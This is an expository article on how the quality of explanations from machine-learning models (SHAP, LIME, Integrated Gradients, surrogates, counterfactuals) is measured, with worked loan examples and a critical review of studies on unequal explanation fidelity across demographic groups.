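# Metrics for inclusiveness, safety and adversarial robustness in explainable AI

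## What an AI explanation is and how its quality is scored

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such models to help decide who gets a loan, extra treatment, bail or a job interview. Many of these models contain millions of numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can tell the reason for an output by reading them. An explanation method takes a model and one input, such as an applicant's file, a chest scan or a sentence, and returns an explanation of the model's output. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable.

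The word "explanation" has no settled technical meaning. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the example of a self-driving car that steers into a wall to spare a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know the purpose of the manoeuvre, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. One explanation will not answer all three questions. It helps to distinguish the reader, who uses the explanation, from the decision subject, whom the model's output is about. A borrower who is refused a loan is usually both, but when a radiologist studies a patient's scan, the radiologist is the reader and the patient is the decision subject.

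Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduced an automatic score for explanations or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups. Few of these scores come with a threshold for what counts as good. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, found no thresholds in fifteen earlier surveys. The scores therefore serve mainly to compare one method with another, usually by an average over test cases. That average can be good even if explanations fail for one group of people, in one dangerous kind of case, or when someone deliberately tries to make them fail.

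### Four explanations of one refusal

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone whose estimate is 0.50 or above. The model's inputs are income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. For one applicant, who earns 30,000 a year, the model estimates a probability of 0.60. The average for all applicants is 0.20.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution. Here the postcode might receive +0.25, income +0.12, debt +0.10 and years in the job −0.07. These numbers and the average of 0.20 add up to 0.60.

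Those numbers have the form that SHAP produces, a method that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from game theory, where the same arithmetic divides a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. The order matters. Revealing the postcode first might lift the estimate from 0.20 to 0.46, a step of 0.26, while revealing it last might lift it from 0.36 to 0.60, a step of 0.24. SHAP averages the steps over every possible order, of which four features have 24:

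$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of M features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Exact computation is hard, so common approximations treat the features as independent, which can produce combinations of values that no real applicant has.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which imitates a model's behavior near a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights of that linear model are the explanation.

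Integrated Gradients suits neural networks, because it needs the slope of the output with respect to each input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say, or perhaps an average applicant) and move in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

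The attributions sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline.

Principled methods can still disagree about very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit for the change in output because it is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the numbers can be changed and gives each half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but they also argue that only Integrated Gradients satisfies a short list of desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of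 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since proved uniqueness using different lists of properties. Such proofs establish which properties an attribution method has, but not whether a reader needs them.

The bank could instead offer a surrogate model, a simple model that is fitted to imitate the complex one and that people can read in its place. The surrogate might be a two-line decision tree that refuses applicants from certain districts who earn under 35,000 and approves everyone else. LIME also fits a surrogate, but only for cases similar to the one being explained.

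A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "With 5,000 more income you would have been approved." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations to help people subject to a decision understand it, contest it, or get a different one next time. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, but several can be true at once. Suppose raising this applicant's income to 35,000 lowers the estimate to 0.49, and an address across the district boundary would lower it as well. If the bank reports only the first, its explanation is true but doesn't reveal the effect of the postcode. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single nearest change.

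The last kind of explanation is a written rationale, such as "We refused this application because the income is low for the sum requested." It is the easiest kind to read but the hardest to check. Dembinsky and colleagues found that only two of their 41 groups of scores had documented use with written explanations, while 25 apply to feature attributions.

### What the scores measure

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. When the explanation is itself a model, called a surrogate, one way to measure faithfulness is fidelity, which is the share of cases on which the surrogate and the original agree, or how closely their outputs match. If the bank's decision tree gives the same answer as the model for 92 out of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 92 per cent. But a surrogate can reach the same answers as the model for different reasons. A tree that used only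 income might reach 90 per cent because low income correlates with living in the penalised districts, and it would still misdescribe the model badly.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reasons people would give, whether or not the model used them. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, such as when the applicant's income rises by 10. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues measure it by the depth of a tree or the number of features with a non-zero weight, and their method, LIME, explicitly balances it against local accuracy.

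Other authors define these terms differently. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), stability is the similarity between ten explanations of the same unchanged input, which tests the method's randomness but not its sensitivity to changes in the input. Dembinsky and colleagues call this similarity between repeated explanations "consistency" and use "continuity" for what this report calls "stability".

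For explanations that highlight part of an input, two widely used faithfulness scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its original output, and r for the highlighted features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

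Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the highlighted features are removed and the rest are kept. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted features are kept. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For the refused applicant, with m(x) = 0.60, we can compare an explanation that highlights the postcode with one that highlights income, removing a feature by averaging the output over other applicants' values for it.

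| Highlighted feature | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Income | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The postcode explanation scores better on both measures. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means the model became more confident after the features cited as its reasons were removed. Sundararajan and colleagues described a weakness of this family of scores in 2017. An image with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network's output may drop for that reason alone.

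### Convincing and wrong

Suppose the bank sends out the rationale about low income. The applicant, the loan officer and the regulator all find it reasonable because a human lender would have mentioned income, so the explanation is highly plausible. But the model gave postcode twice as much weight as income, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists postcode among the features that can stand in for race. The explanation hides the model's reliance on postcode, which is the one fact a regulator would have acted on.

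Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make the same point using the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, they argue, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They add that people should have no part in scoring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

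An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible to people. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A panel scoring plausibility would have marked this explanation down, even though it exposed a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in general.

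Measurements support the distinction, with exceptions. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word counts at an intermediate step in some neural networks. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the passages people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect), while LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13, with 0.06 for random highlighting). LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. Attention agreed better with people on five of them, and LIME did on the other two.

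There is some evidence that faithfulness and plausibility rise together in written explanations. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation on two datasets between GPT-4o's plausibility grades and a causal measure of faithfulness, but warns that the sample was small. The study compared models, and larger models generally produced better explanations, so the correlation is weak support for trusting a particular explanation because it reads well.

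### Four summaries of one list

Each score so far belongs to a single case, so to compare methods, researchers have to turn a list of scores into one number. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks faithfulness measures into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison, and how to aggregate the assessments. Most measures aggregate by taking the mean, often a mean of means. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, comprehensiveness is averaged first over the number of features removed and then over all cases in the dataset.

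In this example, ten applicants each receive an explanation, and each explanation gets a quality score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The explanations for the six applicants in group A score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Those for the four in group B score 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.60 ÷ 10 | 0.66 |
| By group | A: 4.80 ÷ 6; B: 1.80 ÷ 4 | 0.80 and 0.45 |
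| Mean of the worst fifth | (0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 2 | 0.20 |
| Worst case | lowest score | 0.10 |

A method that scored exactly 0.66 for everyone would have the same mean, but users would experience it very differently. The group means show an explanation gap of 0.35.

The third row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. For losses it is the average of the highest ones; for quality scores, the average of the lowest. The evaluator chooses the fraction. Set at the whole list, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the worst case. (Notation is a trap here. In *Just Train Twice* (2021) the symbol α is the size of the worst fraction, so α = 1 gives the mean. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) α = 1 gives the maximum.)

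CVaR is useful when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, because it limits how low the average score of any sufficiently large group can be. The worst four scores in the list average 0.425, so any group of four or more applicants must average at least that much. Group B, for example, averages 0.45. According to *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), Williamson and Menon proposed in 2019 that CVaR be interpreted as the worst average that any subgroup of a given size could have. The bound is tight only if the chosen fraction is close to the share of people in the smallest group that matters. It also depends on which values the fraction is taken from. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes the tail of individual losses from the tail of average losses across subgroups, and *MESD* (2026) uses the tail of the gaps in explanation stability between pairs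 of groups.

The mean can reasonably be defended because it uses every score, whereas the worst case rests on one applicant and may reflect a measurement error. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call searching for single counterexamples unproductive. They argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it will always fail on some input, and that a test every method fails cannot help anyone choose between methods. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks and particular regions of the input space. This is an argument against relying on the bottom row alone and a good reason to use the two rows in between.

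A local surrogate's fidelity is its average accuracy over a neighbourhood of altered inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that even when this average is high, the explanation may be wrong on the cases that share the features it names, which are the cases where the reader applies it. This was seldom a problem in the paper's experiments, which used ten cases per benchmark. For explanations short enough to read, low average error was a good sign of low error on those cases.

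### Inclusiveness, safety and adversarial robustness

The terms "inclusiveness", "safety" and "adversarial robustness" have no standard usage. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, use "robustness" to cover both ordinary variation in the input and deliberate attack. Löfström and colleagues use it for the stability of the model's prediction, not of its explanation. Popoola and Sheppard use "explanation fairness" to mean that people who are alike in every relevant respect should receive the same distribution of explanations, regardless of their protected group. The definitions that follow are working definitions.

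Inclusiveness is how good explanations are for each kind of person, whether that person is the subject of the decision or the reader of the explanation. The natural way to summarize it is to average the quality scores within each group. Where group labels are missing, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst-scoring cases, can be used instead. A score can measure only part of inclusiveness, because an attribution may be equally faithful for two applicants and still be useless to the one who cannot read the chart.

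Safety is the quality of explanations in cases where errors do harm. The lowest scores in the list are only a first approximation of it, because a low score need not mean high stakes. The applicant whose explanation scored 0.10 may have been rightly approved and never have looked at it, while the applicant whose explanation scored 0.70 may have been wrongly refused and have nothing else with which to contest the decision. An evaluator therefore needs information about harm from outside the list before deciding which cases to average.

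Adversarial robustness is the quality of an explanation when an opponent chooses the conditions. The opponent might be an outsider who alters inputs, or the bank itself, if it wants a discriminatory model to pass an audit. The relevant summary is the worst case, but the opponent is not limited to the ten cases on file. Someone who can change an applicant's recorded income by a trivial amount might find a version of the 0.90 case that scores 0.05. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) states that average error can never exceed worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average, but not the reverse. The guarantee must specify what the opponent is allowed to change. With no limit, Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies in full, and every method that simplifies its model will fail somewhere.

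## Whether explanations are equally accurate for every group

Fairness tests usually compare a model's decisions about different groups, such as how often it approves men and women, and leave out its explanations. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that makes the same mistake about a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman exposes the mistake and her physician catches it, but the explanation for the man highlights symptoms that look relevant, and his physician accepts the wrong diagnosis. The man is worse off, but a test of predictions alone would find no unfairness because the two predictions were equally bad.

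Research on differences in explanation quality between groups took shape in 2022. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared the faithfulness, stability, consistency and complexity of explanations across groups, using tabular data and fairly simple models. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) focused on fidelity, the agreement between a surrogate and the model it imitates, and proposed two measures that later work has used.

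### Two measures of the gap

Let q_j be the surrogate's fidelity in group j, q̄ its fidelity over everyone, and G the number of groups. The measures are

$$\Delta=\max_j\,(\bar q-q_j),\qquad \Delta^{\text{group}}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}|q_j-q_k|$$

The maximum fidelity gap from average is the difference between overall fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group. The mean fidelity gap amongst subgroups is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups.

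Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity of 0.95 for 900 people and 0.75 for another 100. Its overall fidelity is 0.93, which sounds good. The gap from average is 0.93 − 0.75 = 0.18, and the gap between the groups is 0.20.

The first measure, the gap from average, depends heavily on group size. With two groups, it equals the gap between them multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population, here 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the 900 people had the fidelity of 0.75 and the 100 had 0.95, the gap between groups would still be 0.20, but the gap from average would fall to 0.02. An auditor who reported only the gap from average would miss a problem affecting nine people in ten. The second measure, the mean gap between pairs of groups, can understate the disparity when there are many groups. If one of five groups gets bad explanations and the other four are equal, only four of the ten pairs differ,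 so the mean gap is 40 per cent of the gap between that group and the others.

### How a surrogate can hide unequal treatment

A regulator who cannot read a model may examine its surrogate instead, for example to see whether the model approves two groups at similar rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove exactly when that works. Write the surrogate's output as the model's output plus an error, E(x) = B(x) + ε(x), and average within each group. The difference in approval rates that the surrogate shows is then

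$$\text{gap}_E=\text{gap}_B+(\bar\varepsilon_1-\bar\varepsilon_0)$$

where the last two terms are the average errors in the two groups. The errors keep their signs: a wrongful approval counts as +1 and a wrongful refusal as −1. The surrogate shows the true gap only if the average signed error is the same in both groups.

Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, while the surrogate approves 60 per cent of group A and 52 per cent of group B.

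| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Surrogate approves | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Average signed error | 0 | +12 points | −12 points |

The regulator sees a gap of 8 points when the real gap is 20. A company could deliberately choose a surrogate that understates the gap, which is one form of fairwashing.

A surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates even when it is equally accurate for both groups. Suppose the model approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and the surrogate disagrees with it about ten people in each group. Fidelity is then 90 per cent for both, and both of the measures above are zero. But if the surrogate refuses ten people in group A whom the model approved, and approves ten in group B whom the model refused, it approves 50 people in each group and the 20-point gap disappears. A surrogate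 can also show the gap correctly while being less accurate for one group. If it is perfect for group A but makes 24 errors in group B, half in each direction, fidelity differs by 24 points but the approval rates match the model's. An auditor who wants to detect hidden discrimination should therefore compare signed errors. A gap in accuracy is evidence that individuals in one group more often get an explanation that does not match the model.

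### The first audit

Balagopalan and colleagues used four datasets common in fairness research. The models had to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), whether a law student will pass the bar exam (LSAC), whether an intensive-care patient will die (MIMIC) and, from criminal records, whether a person will reoffend. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and a small neural network, both without the protected attribute. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate that approximate the whole model: a sparse decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

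These are the gaps for LIME explanations of the neural networks, in percentage points. Here, AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a case the model classified as positive than to one it classified as negative.

| Dataset | Groups | Below average (accuracy) | Between groups (accuracy) | Between groups (AUROC) | Between groups (signed error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
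| LSAC | 5, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| MIMIC | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The paper's main figures are gaps of up to 7 per cent between groups and fidelity up to 21 per cent below average. The largest gap is more than 7 per cent when measured by accuracy, as the Adult row shows. Even when measured by AUROC, the decision tree imitating the logistic regression on MIMIC had a gap of 8.1 points between the sexes. The logistic regression itself predicted death at nearly the same rate for men and women (1.4 points apart), so the explanations were unequal even though the predictions were similar.

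Adult has the largest accuracy gap between groups in the table but the smallest gap in signed error. An auditor using LIME would therefore have misjudged average predictions by less than a point, even though the explanations were much less accurate for one sex. That sex was probably men, because the gap from average is a third of the gap between groups. This means the group with more accurate explanations makes up about a third of the cases, which is roughly the share of women in Adult. The majority group also had the least accurate explanations in other datasets. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, model and whole-model surrogate, fidelity was lowest for the majority in seven, for the smallest group in six, and for neither in three.

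Gaps were mostly small when the model was a logistic regression, presumably because LIME's own local model is also linear. SHAP's gaps were zero everywhere because its attributions add up to the model's output by construction. A score based on matching the output is therefore perfect for every group, even if the individual attributions are useless. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of the features, as people often do for readability, gaps appeared. Retraining the surrogates to protect groups with less accurate explanations reduced some gaps but did not eliminate them.

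To estimate the harm, they simulated an admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations to judge whether applicants will pass the bar exam. The officer's chance of a correct decision depends on two things:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps between men and women produced larger gaps in the officer's accuracy, amounting to over 200 wrong decisions among the roughly 60,000 people who apply to US law schools in a year. The direction of this result follows from the table, which makes poor explanations harmful whenever the model is right. If the model were right less than 52 per cent of the time, the same figures would favor the group with the poor explanations. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment with beer reviews, and those for poor ones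 are the researchers' own estimates. The simulation mainly illustrates how harm could arise, and Balagopalan and colleagues say that its assumptions are strong and must be tested in studies with real users.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

In tabular data, men and women differ in income, occupation and much else, so a gap in explanation accuracy between them may have little to do with sex itself. Dhaini and colleagues got closer to a controlled comparison by using text. Their main dataset, GECO, has 1,610 pairs of sentences such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". The model's task is to identify the gender of either the whole sentence or its subject. A second dataset has 1,675 pairs written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the task is to identify whether a sentence expresses a common stereotype. The third contains unpaired criminal records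 from the COMPAS dataset, converted to text.

They trained five language models on these tasks, from TinyBERT with 14 million parameters to RoBERTa-large with 355 million, and explained them with six attribution methods: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, and versions of the last two that multiply the result by the input. They scored each explanation on seven measures. Four measured faithfulness: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and a "soft" version of each, which blanks out part of a word's numerical representation instead of deleting the word, so that the altered sentence is closer to a real one. Two measured complexity, and one measured sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that a small change to the input can cause.

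For each combination, a standard significance test compared the scores of male and female sentences. Of 5,040 comparisons, 3,647 (72.4 per cent) showed a significant difference, and 2,761 (54.8 per cent) also had what the paper calls a considerable effect size, meaning a Cohen's d of at least 0.2. This is a modest threshold, at which the group averages are a fifth of a standard deviation apart and a random sentence from the better-scoring group scores better than one from the other group about 56 per cent of the time. The share of comparisons that reached the threshold ranged from 49 per cent for Integrated Gradients to 60 per cent for its input-multiplied version, with SHAP at 59 and LIME at 57. The models were almost equally accurate for both genders on GECO. BERT, for example, identified 99.6 per cent of male and 99.1 per cent of female sentences when classifying whole sentences.

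These models may have picked up biases from their original training text. To check, Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on GECO alone, where male and female sentences differ only in their gendered words. More than 80 per cent of these runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the gaps.

The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. In GECO, the model has to predict gender, so comparing male with female sentences also means comparing the model's two output classes. A classifier can solve the task by looking for female words and answering "male" when it finds none. Deleting "she" would then change the output and deleting "he" would not, so comprehensiveness would differ between the genders even with a flawless explanation method. The results on the other datasets are consistent with this explanation.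 With the soft measures, over 95 per cent of comparisons were significant on GECO, against under 40 per cent on COMPAS and under 20 per cent on the stereotypes. Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, however, still differed in 63 and 71.5 per cent of comparisons on the stereotypes.

Repeated testing is also a concern. Dhaini and colleagues applied a 5 per cent threshold to each comparison separately, so about 252 of the 5,040 comparisons would be significant even if no real differences existed. The actual count is 14 times that, which chance cannot explain. But the comparisons are far from independent, because they come from 120 trained models, each scored in 42 ways on the same test sentences. One quirk of one model can therefore produce dozens of significant results.

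A significant result shows that one trained model's explanations differ by gender, but retraining the model can reverse the direction of the difference. For GPT-2 explained by gradients on GECO, one measure gave a significant difference in all five runs, with an average effect of −0.52 and a standard deviation of 3.28. With that average and spread, the effect must have been positive in some runs and negative in others. The study is therefore good evidence that gaps are common, but it only weakly supports the claim that any method systematically disadvantages women or men.

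RoBERTa-large showed fewer gaps on COMPAS, but its true positive rate there was 0 and its true negative rate was 1, which is what a model gets by labelling everyone negative. This limits how far the result supports Dhaini and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may be less prone to gaps.

### Where the gaps come from

An obvious possible cause of unequal accuracy is a shortage of data about the smaller group. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this and three other possible causes with artificial data, in which they controlled how the variables depended on each other. They generated 20,000 cases with a group label, two features and a yes-or-no outcome, trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and measured the fidelity gap of LIME explanations. The largest gaps were all for neural networks.

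| Cause | What they changed | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | One group's share of the training data, from 50% down to 5% | 1.6 points |
| Omitted variable | Hid a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| Covariate shift | Removed part of one group's range of a feature from the training data | 4.5 points |
| Concept shift | Made the same feature mean different things for the two groups | 27.6 points |

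In the bank example, concept shift would mean that years in the current job predict repayment for one group but not the other. In the simulation's strongest setting, a higher value of the feature raised the chance of a positive outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. Real data will seldom be that extreme, so the 27.6 is more useful for ranking causes than for forecasting. On the Adult dataset, Mhasawade and colleagues detected a milder concept shift in how working hours relate to income for men and women. With equal numbers of each in training, they found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points.

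In the simulation, the disadvantaged group's share of the training data had surprisingly little effect on the gap. When the neural network did not receive the group label, its gap was 0.19 points whether that share was 5 or 50 per cent. The effect was somewhat larger on the Adult dataset, where raising the share of men from 5 to 50 per cent cut the gap for one of the logistic regressions from 3.8 points to 1.4. Collecting more data about a group may therefore help, but it will not remove a gap that exists because one simple surrogate is used to describe two different relationships.

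Giving the model the protected attribute generally narrowed the gaps between groups when the attribute changed how the features relate to the outcome, and widened them when it did not. Leaving the attribute out seldom removes the information it carries. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict group membership from the remaining features in all four of their datasets. When they reduced MIMIC to ten features that carry almost no information about sex, the accuracy gaps of the whole-model surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, although AUROC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for decision trees.

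Popoola and Sheppard add a geometric explanation. Linear approximations like LIME's fit badly where data are sparse or the model's output curves sharply, and minorities often fall in such regions. This is plausible for individual cases, but as a general account of which groups get the least accurate explanations, it conflicts with the audit in which the majority fared worst in seven of 16 cases.

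### Comparing the reasons themselves

All the measures so far give each explanation a quality score and compare the scores. Popoola and Sheppard propose to compare the content. Their definition of explanation fairness, called conditional invariance, requires the same distribution of explanations for people who are alike in every relevant respect:

$$P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a\bigr)=P\bigl(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b\bigr)$$

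for every pair of groups a and b and every x. Here E(X) is the explanation, A is the protected attribute, and X_rel contains the features that are relevant to the task, without A and without stand-ins for it. Popoola and Sheppard describe existing measures as partial versions of this condition. One compares average explanation quality by group, another matches similar people from different groups and compares their attributions, and a third switches a person's protected attribute and looks at how the attributions change.

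The definition can detect differences in the reasons for a decision that the fidelity gap misses. Two applicants with the same income and debt might both get loans, one because of income and the other in spite of a postcode, and perfectly accurate explanations would show this difference. The definition's main weakness is that a method can fail the test because its explanations are accurate. If the bank's model penalises certain postcodes and one group tends to live there, faithful explanations will differ between the groups. A method that cited income for everyone would be more likely to pass. Conditional invariance is therefore a useful test of a model when the explanations are already known to be faithful, but a poor test of the explanations themselves.

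The condition also allows some fidelity gaps. Suppose a surrogate is less accurate for people with low incomes, to the same degree in both groups, and group B is poorer. Group B then gets worse explanations on average, but people with equal incomes get equally accurate ones, so the condition holds. Whether this is unfair depends on whether income should excuse a worse explanation, and on who decides which features belong in X_rel. The definition leaves both questions to the evaluator. Testing the condition is harder still, because nobody observes the same applicant as a member of two groups. Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the condition holds.

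### People who belong to several groups

A method can work well on average for women and for Black people but badly for Black women. Kearns and colleagues, studying predictions, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. Balagopalan and colleagues did not check explanations for it because groups defined by more than one attribute would have been too small.

The MESD measure, short for Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity, deals with it by crossing all the protected attributes, so that two sexes and two races give four groups. For each person, it takes a weighted average of the SHAP and LIME attributions, makes K slightly altered copies of the input and scores how little the explanation φ changes:

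$$S(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x^{(k)})\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means no change. The measure then averages S within each group, separately for people with positive and negative true outcomes, and pulls the averages of small groups toward the average for everyone with that outcome. For a group of n people, the group's own average gets a weight of n/(n + λ) and the overall average gets the rest. With λ = 30, a group of ten people with an average stability of 0.65, in a population averaging 0.74, gets an adjusted score of 0.72, while a group of 300 with the same average gets 0.66. The scores for the two outcomes are then combined in proportion to the outcomes' frequency, giving one score per group. Finally, the measure assigns each pair of groups a risk of 1 minus the lower of its two scores and averages the differences in stability over the riskiest pairs, with more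 weight on the riskier ones.

For an ordinary neural network on a dataset about reoffending, *MESD* reports a stability of 0.73 for one of four groups defined by race and gender, and 0.85 to 0.88 for the other three. Combining race and gender helped identify the group with the lower stability, but the adjustment for group size is less convincing. Without it, the same group scored 0.65 in one analysis and the others 0.72 to 0.75. The paper attributes the low score to the small sample in one place and treats it as a real disparity in another, and the adjustment cannot be used to determine which is right. If the disparity is real, the adjustment shrinks the evidence for the people the measure is meant to protect.

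The last step, as printed, has a mathematical flaw. A pair's risk depends only on its less stable member, so all pairs that contain the least stable group have the same risk. With four groups, three of the six pairs share this highest risk. If the evaluator asks for the riskiest 20 per cent, the threshold equals that highest risk and no pair exceeds it. Every weight is then zero, and so is MESD, however large the gap between groups. The published values are above zero, so the experiments must have used a wider tail or a different calculation. MESD also measures only stability, so an explanation that is always the same gets a perfect score even if it is always wrong.

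### Should explanations be equally good?

The argument for equal quality has four premises.

1. People use explanations to find errors, contest decisions and plan their next application.
2. They do these things less well with a less accurate explanation.
3. Membership of a protected group is no reason to get a worse one.
4. The institution could have done better for the group that got it.

Premise 2 has the weakest support, since it was assumed in the simulation of the admissions officer. The argument can avoid it by drawing, as *MESD* does, on the psychology of procedural justice. People accept unfavourable outcomes more readily if they think the process was fair, so a worse process may be a wrong even when it changes no outcome. Premise 3 is hard to deny as stated, but there is room for dispute about cases like the low-income one above, where the gap follows a feature that differs between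 groups. Premise 4 has good evidence. On Adult with a neural network, the accuracy gap between men and women was 20.6 points with LIME, 3.4 with a decision tree and 2.4 with an additive model. These are different kinds of explanation, but an institution's choice among them still affects the size of the gap.

One objection is that making explanations worse can also make them equal. In the example of 900 and 100 people, lowering the score for the 900 from 0.95 to 0.75 closes the gap but helps nobody. In practice, when Balagopalan and colleagues removed all features related to race from LSAC, the models gave every student the same prediction, so the fidelity gaps were zero but the explanations were trivial.

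They suggest choosing the explanation method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group instead. Fidelities of 0.90 and 0.80 would then rank above both 0.75 for everyone and the original 0.95 and 0.75. This is a better rule, but it needs a limit, because it would also rank 0.80 and 0.76 above the original, lowering fidelity by 0.15 for 900 people to raise it by 0.01 for 100. The premises support a duty to avoid shortfalls that the institution could fix at reasonable cost. The gap between groups is useful for finding such shortfalls, but closing it should not be the target.

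The other objection is that small groups can show a fidelity gap by chance. Suppose five groups of 20 people each have a true fidelity of 0.90. A single group's measured fidelity can easily fall anywhere between 0.77 and 1, and the lowest of the five will average about 0.82. The maximum gap from average would then be around 0.08, even though the true gap is zero. Significance tests do not necessarily help, because neither gap measure can be negative. Five repetitions that each show some gap, however tiny, will therefore pass a one-sided test of the kind Balagopalan and colleagues used, with a p-value of 1 in 32.

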